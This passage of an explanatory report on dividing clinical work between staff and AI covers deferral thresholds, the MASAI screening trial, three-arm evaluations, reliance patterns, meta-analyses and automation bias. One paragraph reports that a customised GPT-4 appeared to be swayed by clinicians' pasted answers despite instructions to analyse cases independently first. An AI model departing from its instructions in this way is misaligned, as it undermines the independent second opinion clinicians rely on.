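It is unclear how far this applies to experts at work. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used non-students. Only one of those four measured manual performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect of automation among air traffic controllers. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning then tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full-scale simulator and did not find the trade-off either. Wickens and colleagues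 replied that this was not a proper test. Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier published results from a nuclear-plant simulator do leave out manual takeover, though they cover routine performance, workload and awareness.

A hospital therefore has reason to be cautious about automating decisions that staff might suddenly have to make themselves again, but it has no good estimate of how much the performance of experienced staff would drop. It could get a better estimate by having staff rehearse with the AI switched off.

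### Designing for mutual dependence

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed coactive design for people working with robots. It starts from what the person and the machine need from each other. The designer lists the parts of a task and asks, for each part, whether the person and the machine could each do it alone or with help, and whether the other could provide that help. The answers show what each must be able to observe and predict about the other, and what each must be able to direct the other to do.

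In the sepsis case, an AI can follow the trends of 30 patients at once, which a nurse cannot do, but only the nurse can see the patients. The nurse needs to know which readings the AI's forecast used, how old they are and when the forecast will update, and needs a way to correct it when a slipped sensor gives a wrong pulse reading. The screen also needs a place for the nurse to record worry about a patient. A list of who does what would probably have left out most of these requirements.

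The method identifies requirements but doesn't guarantee that the finished team will perform better. It also becomes laborious as the number of machines grows. When Jamieson and Skraaning worked on plans for highly automated nuclear plants, they had to ask whether operators should deal with many automated agents separately or through a single agent, and whether one crew member should handle the exchanges or the whole crew should share them. They found no useful guidance in the research on levels of automation. A hospital that buys several AI tools will have the same questions.

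### Deferral

A hospital can also divide the cases instead of the task. In deferral, the AI decides the cases it is likely to get right and passes the others to a person. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call this delegation, because either the AI or the person makes the final judgement in each case, but not both.

The usual method is a threshold on the AI's confidence. Take the earlier example of a person who is right in 76% of cases and an AI that is right in 80%, and suppose that 1,000 past cases with known answers look like this:

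| AI's confidence | Cases | AI right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 500 | 475 | 420 |
| 70% to 89% | 300 | 225 | 216 |
| Below 70% | 200 | 100 | 124 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 800 | 760 |

If the AI hands the person every case below 70%, together they get 475 + 225 + 124 = 824 answers right, or 82.4%, which is more than either gets alone. Raising the threshold to 90% lowers the total to 475 + 216 + 124 = 815 and gives the person 500 cases to judge instead of 200.

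In the middle group, the AI is right in 75% of cases and the person in only 72%, because these cases are harder than average for the person too. A hospital that knew only the person's overall accuracy of 76% would expect the person to do slightly better than the AI on this group, and would choose the wrong threshold. Similarly, Campagner and colleagues cite a mathematical result showing that a rule using only the overall accuracy of the person and the AI cannot in general do better than both.

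The best threshold also depends on how much work the person must do and how much harm mistakes cause. At 70%, the person judges 200 cases to gain 24 correct answers, or about eight cases per answer gained. That is worthwhile if each answer could save a life, but perhaps not if the task is sorting email. When some mistakes are much worse than others, as with missed sepsis, the hospital should compare the expected harm of each choice instead of counting correct answers.

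The example assumes that the person will still get 124 of the 200 hardest cases right. But the person earned that score while also seeing easy cases, and may do better or worse when left with only the hard ones, which are another version of Bainbridge's leftover work. The hospital should therefore measure the score again after the change.

If a person and an AI both assess every case, designers need a rule for resolving disagreements. Suppose each detects 80% of sepsis cases and correctly clears 90% of other patients, and their errors are independent. If a hospital acts when either one flags sepsis, it detects 96% of cases but clears only 81% of other patients. If it acts only when both do, it clears 99% but detects only 64%. Campagner and colleagues note that the stricter rule can be more accurate when a disease is rare, because it prevents many false alarms. But when a disease kills within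 hours, a hospital may reasonably accept more false alarms to miss fewer cases.

### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial, in Sweden's national breast-screening programme, tested the use of AI to decide how much human attention each case gets. It randomly assigned women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to AI-supported screening.

In the AI group, a program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the program's marks on suspicious areas. The program's makers designed the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would score 10. A hundred examinations should therefore need about 110 readings instead of 200, or 45% fewer.

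In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews the trial's three analyses. In the first, which covered 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it. Chance could have explained the difference, but detection had clearly not dropped sharply with fewer readings. Radiologists called back 2.2% of women in the AI group for more tests and 2.0% in the other group, and 1.5% of each group had a false alarm.

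In the analysis of all 105,934 women, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 without, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). The number of readings fell by 44%, close to the reduction expected from the design.

The third analysis counted interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds, because finding more cancers at screening would be less reassuring if more also appeared afterwards. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI support met the trial's test for being no worse, but the trial did not show that it reduced interval cancers. AI-supported screening also detected a larger share of all cancers (80.5% against 73.8%) and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women (98.5%).

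None of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers might not have appeared before the next round. Finding them early could save lives, but some might never have needed treatment. Measuring either effect would take longer follow-up.

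The trial is strong evidence for the arrangement as a whole, but it cannot separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the marks. Radiologists with AI did better than standard double reading, but the trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it does not show that they achieved complementarity. Few of the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled divided the work in advance, so a large trial of such a design is especially useful.

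### When the AI should do the whole task

Keeping a person in every decision makes the results worse when the AI is clearly better. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors reasoned through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. The doctors' involvement therefore lowered the score on the work the trial tested. But somebody had already gathered the facts and written them down, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 could have replaced a doctor at the bedside.

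People may also correct an AI less often as it gets better. Campagner and colleagues examined seven clinical case studies and described a "dominance trap", in which an AI that greatly outperforms people discourages them from correcting its mistakes. If the person rarely corrects anything, requiring their signature on every decision adds delay but little protection.

Some medical AI already works alone. In a trial that Sánchez reports, a program checked the eyes of 900 people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. No specialist reviewed the images before the patient got a result. The program detected 87.2% of cases and cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, which met the targets agreed with the US regulator.

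Suppose that 200 people in a group of 1,000 have the disease. At those rates, the program would refer about 249 people, including 174 of the 200, and miss the other 26. Specialists would no longer need to look at all 1,000 sets of images, but they would still examine and treat the people referred, deal with images the program could not read, and check a sample of the people it cleared. They would also decide whether 26 missed cases is acceptable and keep a way to screen patients when the program is unavailable. Holmberg and colleagues note that a fully automated system usually still needs oversight, though not of every decision.

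### A procedure for choosing

1. **Write down one decision and its four stages.** Note who does each stage now and what information they use. Keep "give antibiotics" separate from "order a blood test", because the best division may differ.
2. **Test the person and the AI separately on the same local cases.** Break the results down by the AI's confidence and by type of error. Two overall percentages are not enough to set a threshold.
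3. **Choose the simplest division that fits the results.** If the AI is better in every group of cases and the remaining errors are tolerable, consider automating the decision. If it is better only in some groups, use deferral. If the person has important information that the AI lacks, let the AI gather and analyse the data and leave the selection to the person.
4. **Plan for a failure at three in the morning.** Decide who would take over, how quickly, and what they would need to know. If nobody could do it in time, lower the degree of automation or provide a backup.
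5. **List what the person and the AI need from each other.** The person should be able to see what the AI is doing, predict what it will do next and correct it. Give people a way to enter anything important that the AI cannot observe.
6. **Describe the job that remains as if advertising it.** If it consists of watching a screen for eight hours in case of a rare error, change the division. Where possible, let the person do the work and have the machine check it.
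7. **Try the whole arrangement with the people who will use it.** Include cases the AI gets wrong and a period with it switched off. Compare the results with each side working alone, and repeat the test when the AI or the mix of cases changes.

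## Testing whether person and AI together beat either alone

To find out whether staff and an AI together do better than either alone, a hospital needs a test with three arms. Staff judge a set of cases by themselves, the AI judges the same cases by itself, and staff judge them with the AI's help. The team shows augmentation if it does better than the staff, and complementarity if it also does better than the AI. A study therefore can't demonstrate complementarity without measuring the AI alone.

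Many studies don't report the AI's score alone. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, tested RaDaR, a language model that suggests rare diseases a patient might have. They randomly assigned 84 physicians to diagnose five cases with either internet search alone or internet search plus RaDaR. Among the 76 who finished, accuracy was 28.0% with search alone and 49.4% with RaDaR. The gain is large, but without RaDaR's own score on those cases, we can't tell whether the physicians improved on its suggestions or made them worse. If RaDaR alone would have scored 40%, the team achieved complementarity, but if it would have scored 60%, the physicians' involvement lowered accuracy by about 11 points.

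The AI-only arm is usually the cheapest of the three because it needs no participants, but it isn't always possible. Sánchez reviews a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients in which software that marks suspicious spots on the video raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. The software can't steer the instrument, so researchers could measure its standalone accuracy only on recorded video.

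*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that, because regulators require human oversight, the relevant question is whether physicians do better with AI than without it, not how well the AI scores alone. That is a fair standard for deciding whether to use a product. But a hospital that also knows the AI's score can see how much good advice its staff are rejecting, and may change how it trains them or divides the work.

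For a fair comparison, everyone should get the same cases and information, and the graders shouldn't know whose answers they are reading. The AI arm should use the AI as the hospital would run it, because a prompt researchers have spent weeks refining may score better than the questions busy staff would type.

Researchers must also choose how to compare people with and without help. Often each person answers, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. This records every change of mind, but some of the improvement may come from thinking twice, and people may stick to an answer they have already given. Giving the advice to only one of two separate groups avoids both problems, but then researchers can't tell what an assisted person would have answered alone.

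### Counting who was right

When each person answers before and after seeing the advice, a case can turn out in eight ways. Campagner and colleagues call these reliance patterns and give each a three-digit code. The digits stand for the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The table below gives the pattern counts for two of the seven clinical studies they analysed.

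| Code | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Both were right, and so was the final decision | 947 | 6,464 |
| 110 | Both were right, but the person switched to a wrong answer | 11 | 173 |
| 101 | The person rightly overruled the AI | 202 | 954 |
| 100 | The person gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one | 21 | 540 |
| 011 | The person accepted the AI's correction | 46 | 827 |
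| 010 | The person wrongly overruled the AI | 238 | 251 |
| 001 | Both were wrong, but the person then found the right answer | 1 | 245 |
| 000 | Both were wrong, and so was the final decision | 82 | 1,126 |

The condition for complementarity follows from adding up the right answers:

- team right = 001 + 011 + 101 + 111
- AI right = 010 + 011 + 110 + 111
- person right = 100 + 101 + 110 + 111

The team and the AI share 011 and 111, which cancel out. The team therefore beats the AI only if

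101 + 001 > 010 + 110

In other words, the cases in which the person put the AI's mistakes right must outnumber those in which the person spoiled a right answer from the AI. The team and the person share 101 and 111, so the team beats the person only if

011 + 001 > 100 + 110

Complementarity requires both conditions to hold. Neither includes 111 or 000, so cases where the person, the AI and the two together are all right or all wrong don't affect the result. A hospital that tests a product mostly on easy cases will learn very little about how its staff and the AI work together.

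### Knee scans and colonoscopy videos

In the knee study, radiologists classified lesions on MRI scans with advice from a simulated AI. Across 1,548 decisions, the radiologists alone were right in 76%, the AI alone in 80% and the team in 77%. The team got 47 decisions right that the radiologists alone got wrong, and 32 wrong that they got right. Compared with the AI, the team got 203 decisions right that the AI got wrong, and 249 wrong that the AI got right.

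The radiologist or the AI, but not both, was right in 507 cases. The final decision was right in 248 of these (49%), about the same as choosing between the two at random. If the radiologists had decided all 507 correctly and kept their other answers the same, the team would have scored about 95%.

Campagner and colleagues attribute failures like this one to the dominance trap, but there is no sign in their counts that people had stopped correcting the AI. When a radiologist was right and the AI was wrong, the radiologist kept the right answer in 202 of 223 cases (91%). When the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong, the radiologist switched in only 46 of 284 cases (16%), so the radiologists rejected most of the advice that would have corrected them.

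In the other three studies where the team failed to beat the AI, clinicians showed the same pattern, keeping about 85% of their right answers when the AI was wrong but accepting only 34% to 41% of the corrections they needed. All seven studies asked clinicians to answer first, which may have made them less willing to change their minds. Whatever the cause, a hospital with results like these would do harm by training its staff to be more suspicious of the AI.

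The colorectal study had a better result. Endoscopists judged video clips of growths in the bowel with advice from a real AI tool. They were right in 77% of cases alone, the AI in 73%, and the team in 80%. Both conditions for beating either alone hold. The team was right in 1,199 cases that the AI got wrong (954 + 245), compared with 424 where only the AI was right or the team overturned a shared correct answer (251 + 173). It also corrected 1,072 of the endoscopists' errors (827 + 245) and got 713 cases wrong that they had judged correctly alone (540 + 173). When only one of the two was right, the final decision was right 69% of the time. The endoscopists accepted 77% of the AI's correct advice when they had been wrong, although the AI was less accurate than they were overall.

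Three of the seven studies found complementarity. The clinicians were at least slightly more accurate than the AI in those three, and the AI was more accurate in the other four. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If complementarity depends on this, the result of one of the three studies, on ulcerative colitis, is surprising, because the clinicians rejected the AI's corrections 345 times and accepted them 174 times. The team still scored 84%, against 83% for the clinicians and 80% for the AI, because the clinicians were right more often than wrong when they overruled the AI.

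The knee study's team beat the radiologists by 47 − 32 = 15 cases. That gain could be luck, because a rough margin of error, twice the square root of 47 + 32, is about 18 cases. The team fell short of the AI by 46 cases, only just outside the margin of about 43 for that comparison. The real margins are wider, because the same radiologists judged many scans and their decisions are not independent. A hospital that tries out a product on 200 cases could easily miss differences of this size.

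### When both make the same mistake

If a person and an AI both give the same wrong answer, choosing between their answers cannot help. How often this happens sets a ceiling on what the team can achieve by settling disagreements:

ceiling = 100% − share of cases that both get wrong

In the earlier example, the person was right in 76% of cases and the AI in 80%, and independent errors gave a ceiling of 95.2%. If the person instead gets wrong every case that the AI gets wrong, both are wrong in 20% of cases and the ceiling falls to 80%, the AI's own score. The person and the AI are as accurate as before, but choosing between their answers can no longer beat the AI alone.

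In the knee study, the person's errors were close to independent of the AI's. Full independence would have meant about 73 cases in which both were wrong, and there were 83. In the colorectal study, independence would have meant about 660 such cases, but there were 1,371, which lowered the ceiling on combined accuracy to 87%. Some clips were probably hard for both the endoscopists and the AI. The knee study used a simulated AI, so a real product's errors may be less independent.

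Researchers can also build the overlap into a statistical model, such as the Bayesian one that Steyvers and colleagues published in 2022 for combining human and AI predictions. Such models can estimate how much a combination should gain, but Campagner and colleagues point out that they often need strong assumptions, such as normally distributed data.

The most accurate AI may therefore not be the one that works best with a hospital's staff. Suppose staff are right in 76% of cases. An AI with 80% accuracy that makes mostly the same errors as they do might reach at most 84% with them, while an AI with 75% accuracy and independent errors could reach up to 94%. The less accurate AI is the better choice only if staff can tell when to believe it, so the hospital would still have to test both.

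### What the pooled experiments found

A meta-analysis combines many experiments into one estimate. Vaccaro and colleagues did this for human-AI teams in 2024, and their automated successor, *AutoAnalysis*, covers newer experiments with generative AI. Both express results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average assisted person does better than about 70% of people working alone.

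| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 106 experiments, 370 results | 420 papers, 1,955 results |
| Team against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. In both analyses, AI helped people on average, but person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

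Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, caution that the 2024 analysis mostly pooled experiments with older, often simple systems, so its numbers may not apply to work with current ones. The 2026 analysis partly addresses their concern, because it found the same pattern using only studies of generative AI, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis.

Results varied widely around these averages. In the 2024 analysis, the most important factor was who was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Campagner's seven studies divide the same way. The pattern fits Vaccaro and colleagues' hypothesis that skilled people are better at judging when to trust themselves, since a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis.

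Results also depended on the type of task. Teams did worse than the better of the person or AI alone on decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), and seemed to do better when creating something such as a text or an image (0.19). The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

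In the 2024 analysis, whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, working with AI improved people's results more when the AI explained its advice. Dividing the work between person and AI was also associated with better results in 2026, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. The 2024 analysis had included only three experiments with a division planned in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the 2026 patterns as ideas to test. Experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways, such as using easier tasks or more experienced participants.

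Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis include a score for the AI alone, so the figure of −0.35 is based on less than a tenth of them. Researchers who test the AI alone may also study different tasks from those who don't.

Another weakness of the 2026 analysis is that AI agents did nearly all the work. They screened 15,495 records, chose 2,403 papers to read in full, accepted 420 and extracted the numbers. An agent can distort the result by misreading a study's design or taking a figure from the wrong row, and a paper it wrongly rejects at the start is not reconsidered. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had another company's model check more, but two models can make the same mistake. They call for larger independent audits. The agreement with the 2024 analysis, which was done by hand, is reassuring about the overall direction but less so about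 the finer comparisons.

### Where the combination has won

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, found complementarity in a classroom experiment with 69 participants. Each participant managed a shop's stock in a game, deciding each period how much of a product to order. Ordering too little lost sales, and ordering too much added storage costs. A standard formula recommended an order each period. In some games, a language model also saw the formula's recommendation, then made its own and explained it.

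People with only the formula scored 0.466 on a profit scale, and the language model alone scored 0.482. People who saw the model's recommendation and made the final decision scored 0.534, about 10% more than the better of the two alternatives, taken game by game. When people could only give the model general guidance every four periods, the score was 0.464, so the benefit depended on letting them place the orders themselves.

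An average like this can rise without anyone doing better than both alternatives, since weak players might copy the AI while strong players ignore it. Baek and colleagues could not check each player directly, because nobody played the same game with and without the model, so they compared the distribution of scores in the two groups. For example, if 70% of people would score below a certain mark with the better of their own play and the AI's, but only 40% of people playing with the AI score below it, at least 30% must have done better with the AI than both their own play and the AI's would have done alone. With the real scores, this minimum was between 30% and 60%, depending on the game.

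The players helped by noticing things the model sometimes missed. In one game, some shipments never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock on its way. The model did not always detect this, and players responded by ordering more. In another game, players ordered fewer blazers in summer and more as autumn approached.

The result has limits. People working without the AI still had a formula to help them, as is normal in this kind of work. The average player's gain over the better of their own score and the AI's was clear in only one of the three games.

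A team can also combine human and AI answers without anyone reading the AI's advice. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a study of more than 2,100 written cases and over 40,000 diagnoses from medical professionals and five AI models. The researchers simulated groups by pooling the separate diagnoses. Groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the individual human diagnosticians, but mixed groups did better than groups of only people or only AI. Adding just one AI model to a group of people, or one person to a group of models, substantially improved the results.

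The researchers attribute this to people and AI models making different errors. When the AI models failed, people often knew the answer. Pooling also keeps the judgements separate, so nobody gives up a right answer because the AI gave a fluent wrong one. But several people must diagnose the same patient, which few hospitals can manage for routine cases. The study tested only diagnosis, using written cases, so it doesn't establish that patients would get better treatment.

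### The GPT-4 trial and what came after

The best-known case of a
person and AI together doing worse than the AI alone is the trial mentioned earlier, in which GPT-4 scored 92% and doctors using it scored 76%. Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran the trial in late 2023 with 50 US physicians and reported it in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored the whole answer, so the percentages measure the quality of the reasoning as well as the accuracy of the diagnosis.

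Physicians with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher than those without it, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so GPT-4 may have helped a little or done slight harm. The 92% is also uncertain because it comes from three runs through the six cases, and the lead of GPT-4 alone over physicians without it could have been from 2 to 30 points. The researchers had refined the prompt for those runs, while the physicians wrote their own, and 14 of the 50 had used the program at most once before. Some of GPT-4's lead may therefore have come from the researchers' skill in using it.

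Later trials have more often found that AI helps physicians. In the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) but took about two minutes longer per case. Adding a physician still did not automatically improve on GPT-4 alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

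In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to solve the problem of physicians not knowing how to use the AI by customising GPT-4 to give its own diagnosis, compare it with the clinician's, and set out where the two agreed and disagreed. They tested it with 70 clinicians, using the same scoring as the 2023 trial. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered first and then consulted the AI, and 85% when they started with the AI. The AI alone scored 87% in the paper's results, but 90% in its summary. Clinicians clearly did better with the new design than with conventional resources, but they did not outscore the AI alone.

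Everett and colleagues also noticed that when clinicians pasted in their own answers along with the case, the AI appeared to take those answers into account, although its instructions were to analyse the case independently first. This matters for error overlap because a second opinion that starts from the first is likely to repeat its mistakes. A hospital can prevent this influence by sending the AI the case without the clinician's answer.

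In the most detailed of the recent studies, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions each. After each answer, the physician saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Across the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. The counts imply that the AI alone was right in 87.5% of cases, so physician and AI together again did worse than the AI alone. The physicians rightly kept their own answer against the AI 31 times but failed to adopt its right answer 61 times, much like the radiologists in the knee study. No group reconsidered its answers without the AI, so some of the improvement may be due to the second look.

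Chanda and colleagues used Llama-4 Scout, which a clinic could run on its own computers. On a larger set of similar questions, GPT-5 scored about 93%. A better AI would probably have helped the physicians more, but it would also have made complementarity harder to achieve, because the team would have had a higher score to beat.

Other recent results are mixed. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), physicians listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of cases with an AI assistant and 62.3% without it. The study had only 13 physicians, who could not look anything up when working without the AI, and at least one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker. In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*,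 ordinary AI advice raised accuracy by 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance.

Several later trials have found gains when physicians get AI help, so the 2023 result is no longer representative. But none of the later diagnosis trials that also scored the AI alone found that physicians and AI together did better than the AI.

### Is accuracy too narrow a target?

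*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* sets out several objections to judging a team by whether it beats both of its members. One is that such a team can still perform badly. If a person is right in 40% of cases and an AI in 45%, a team that is right in 50% has achieved complementarity but is still too inaccurate for a hospital to use.

An overall gain can also hide harm to some patients. Suppose the better of the person and the AI, working alone, is right in 80% of cases in every patient group. Together, they are right for 85% of 900 patients from the majority group but only 65% of 100 patients from a minority group. The team's overall accuracy is 83%, so it passes the test even though it makes care worse for the minority group.

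Another objection is that complementarity is measured on past cases whose answers are now known. A doctor can't tell from it whether to believe the AI about the next patient. It may also disappear when the developer updates the AI or when the hospital starts seeing different kinds of patients.

The paper responds by keeping the measure but drawing a weaker conclusion from it. If a team has repeatedly done better on a particular task than either the person or the AI alone, that is evidence that its way of working is reliable, and it gives a patient or regulator some reason to accept the team's answers. They should weigh this alongside other evidence, such as whether the results hold after an update, whether the staff are competent to use the AI and whether someone is accountable for mistakes. This seems right, and it fits how hospitals treat other evidence. Doctors would be foolish to ignore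 a good drug trial, even though it doesn't settle whether a particular patient should take the drug.

The paper also recommends aiming for "efficient complementarity", which takes account of the time, effort and training required to achieve the gain. The trial of patient management found a gain over physicians alone, not complementarity, but it still shows why efficiency matters. Two extra minutes per case adds up to more than three hours over a hundred cases. A hospital would have to decide whether 6.5 points on a grading scale is worth that time. The answer depends on how much patients would benefit, which a trial with written cases cannot measure.

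## Why people stop checking a reliable machine

Checking an AI's answer takes time, and when the AI is reliable, most checks find nothing wrong. A nurse who has looked into forty sepsis warnings and agreed with every one has some reason to look less closely at the forty-first. This becomes complacency only if the nurse checks less than the AI's error rate warrants, and the right amount of checking is hard to determine.

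### Attention moves to other work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice when it failed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some people, either high or low, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

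After about 20 minutes, people whose routine was constant in its reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine alternated between high and low reliability. High accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because some people in the constant group had a routine that was always poor. The alternation may have kept reminding the other group that the routine could fail.

When monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. In this experiment, therefore, people became complacent only when they had other tasks. A hospital that tests an AI with clinicians whose only task is to check it will probably overestimate how many errors they would catch on a busy ward.

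In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the later research and concluded that complacency and automation bias both depend on where people direct their attention, and affect experts as well as beginners. People may not look at the evidence behind a machine's answer, or may look at it without taking it in.

People can miss what they are looking at even when no machine is helping them. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it. An AI that marks every abnormality might draw attention to things people overlook, but if it marks only some, a radiologist may concentrate on those and miss the rest.

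### Errors of omission and commission

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999, and Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said that the gauges and map never were.

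Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Skitka calls these misses errors of omission. Students with the aid also made errors of commission, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

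On average, the students estimated that about 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%. But those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions, where 1 would be a perfect match. These correlations don't show whether the feeling caused the errors.

Even so, the aid improved overall performance. Of the 88 events it handled correctly, students with the aid responded correctly to 83.0 and those without it to 71.9. That gain of about 11 outweighed a loss of about six on the other 12 events, so the final scores were 88.7 out of 100 with the aid and 83.7 without it.

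Adding a second person may not help a hospital catch what the first one missed. In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no difference in either kind of error. The second person also had multiplication problems to do, so the experiment did not test two people giving the screen their full attention. But earlier research on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group, gives another reason to doubt that a second person would help. In one study that Skitka cites, people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

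### Trust and recent experience

Lee and See (2004) argue in *Trust in Automation* that trust guides how much people rely on a machine they cannot fully understand. They distinguish misuse, which is relying on a machine inappropriately, from disuse, which is rejecting what it can do. Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's real abilities. Kraus (2019) writes in *The more you know* that a user with perfectly calibrated trust would show neither misuse nor disuse.

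Trust can match a machine's average performance and still be wrong about individual cases. Suppose an AI is right in 99% of adult cases and 80% of children's cases, or 95% overall. A doctor who trusts it at 95% for everyone trusts it too much with children and slightly too little with adults. Lee and See call how precisely a person's trust reflects such differences in ability its "resolution".

When errors are rare, people also have trouble learning from their own experience how reliable a machine is. If an AI is 95% accurate, about 36% of new users will see no mistakes in their first 20 cases. An unlucky colleague might see two mistakes in the first five cases and give up on the same product. It is reasonable for both to draw conclusions from experience, but a hospital with thousands of past cases can give them a better estimate of the AI's accuracy.

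### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 yes-or-no answers from an AI that is 95% accurate. The reviewer catches half of the 50 errors but wrongly overrules 3% of the 950 correct answers. The review therefore fixes 25 answers and spoils 28.5, which lowers accuracy slightly. The table repeats the calculation for a weaker and a stronger AI.

| AI's accuracy | AI's errors | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after review |
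|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 24 | 87.6% |
| 95% | 50 | 25 | 28.5 | 94.65% |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 29.7 | 96.53% |

At 99%, the review does harm even if the reviewer catches all ten errors, because it still spoils almost 30 right answers. In general, review raises accuracy only if

share of right answers spoiled < share of errors caught × (AI's error rate / AI's accuracy)

When an AI is 95% accurate, a reviewer who catches half its errors improves overall accuracy only if they spoil fewer than 2.6% of its right answers. When the AI is 99% accurate, that limit drops to 0.5%.

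A 3% rate of wrongly overruling the AI may be optimistic. In the knee-scan study that Campagner and colleagues analysed, the final decision was right in 203 of the 306 cases the AI got wrong (66%), but wrong in 249 of the 1,242 cases the AI got right (20%). At the same rates, radiologists using an AI that was 95% accurate would correct 33 errors in 1,000 cases and replace 190 right answers with wrong ones. They might defer more to a better AI, but a hospital should measure this instead of assuming it.

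Each error caught also takes more review work as the AI becomes more accurate. At three minutes a case, a reviewer who catches half the errors spends two hours per corrected error when the AI is 95% accurate and ten hours when it is 99% accurate. The share of errors caught will probably fall too, because people miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

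Review can still be worthwhile when the mistakes it corrects are more harmful than the ones it introduces. At 99% accuracy, review corrects five wrong answers and makes about 30 correct answers wrong, so each corrected mistake would have to be, on average, more than about six times as harmful as each new one.

The reviewer can also check only the cases in which the AI is least confident, as in deferral. Suppose that 100 such cases contain 30 of the 50 errors made by the AI that is 95% accurate. With the same skill, the reviewer would correct 15 wrong answers and make about two right answers wrong, in a tenth of the time needed to review every case.

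### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

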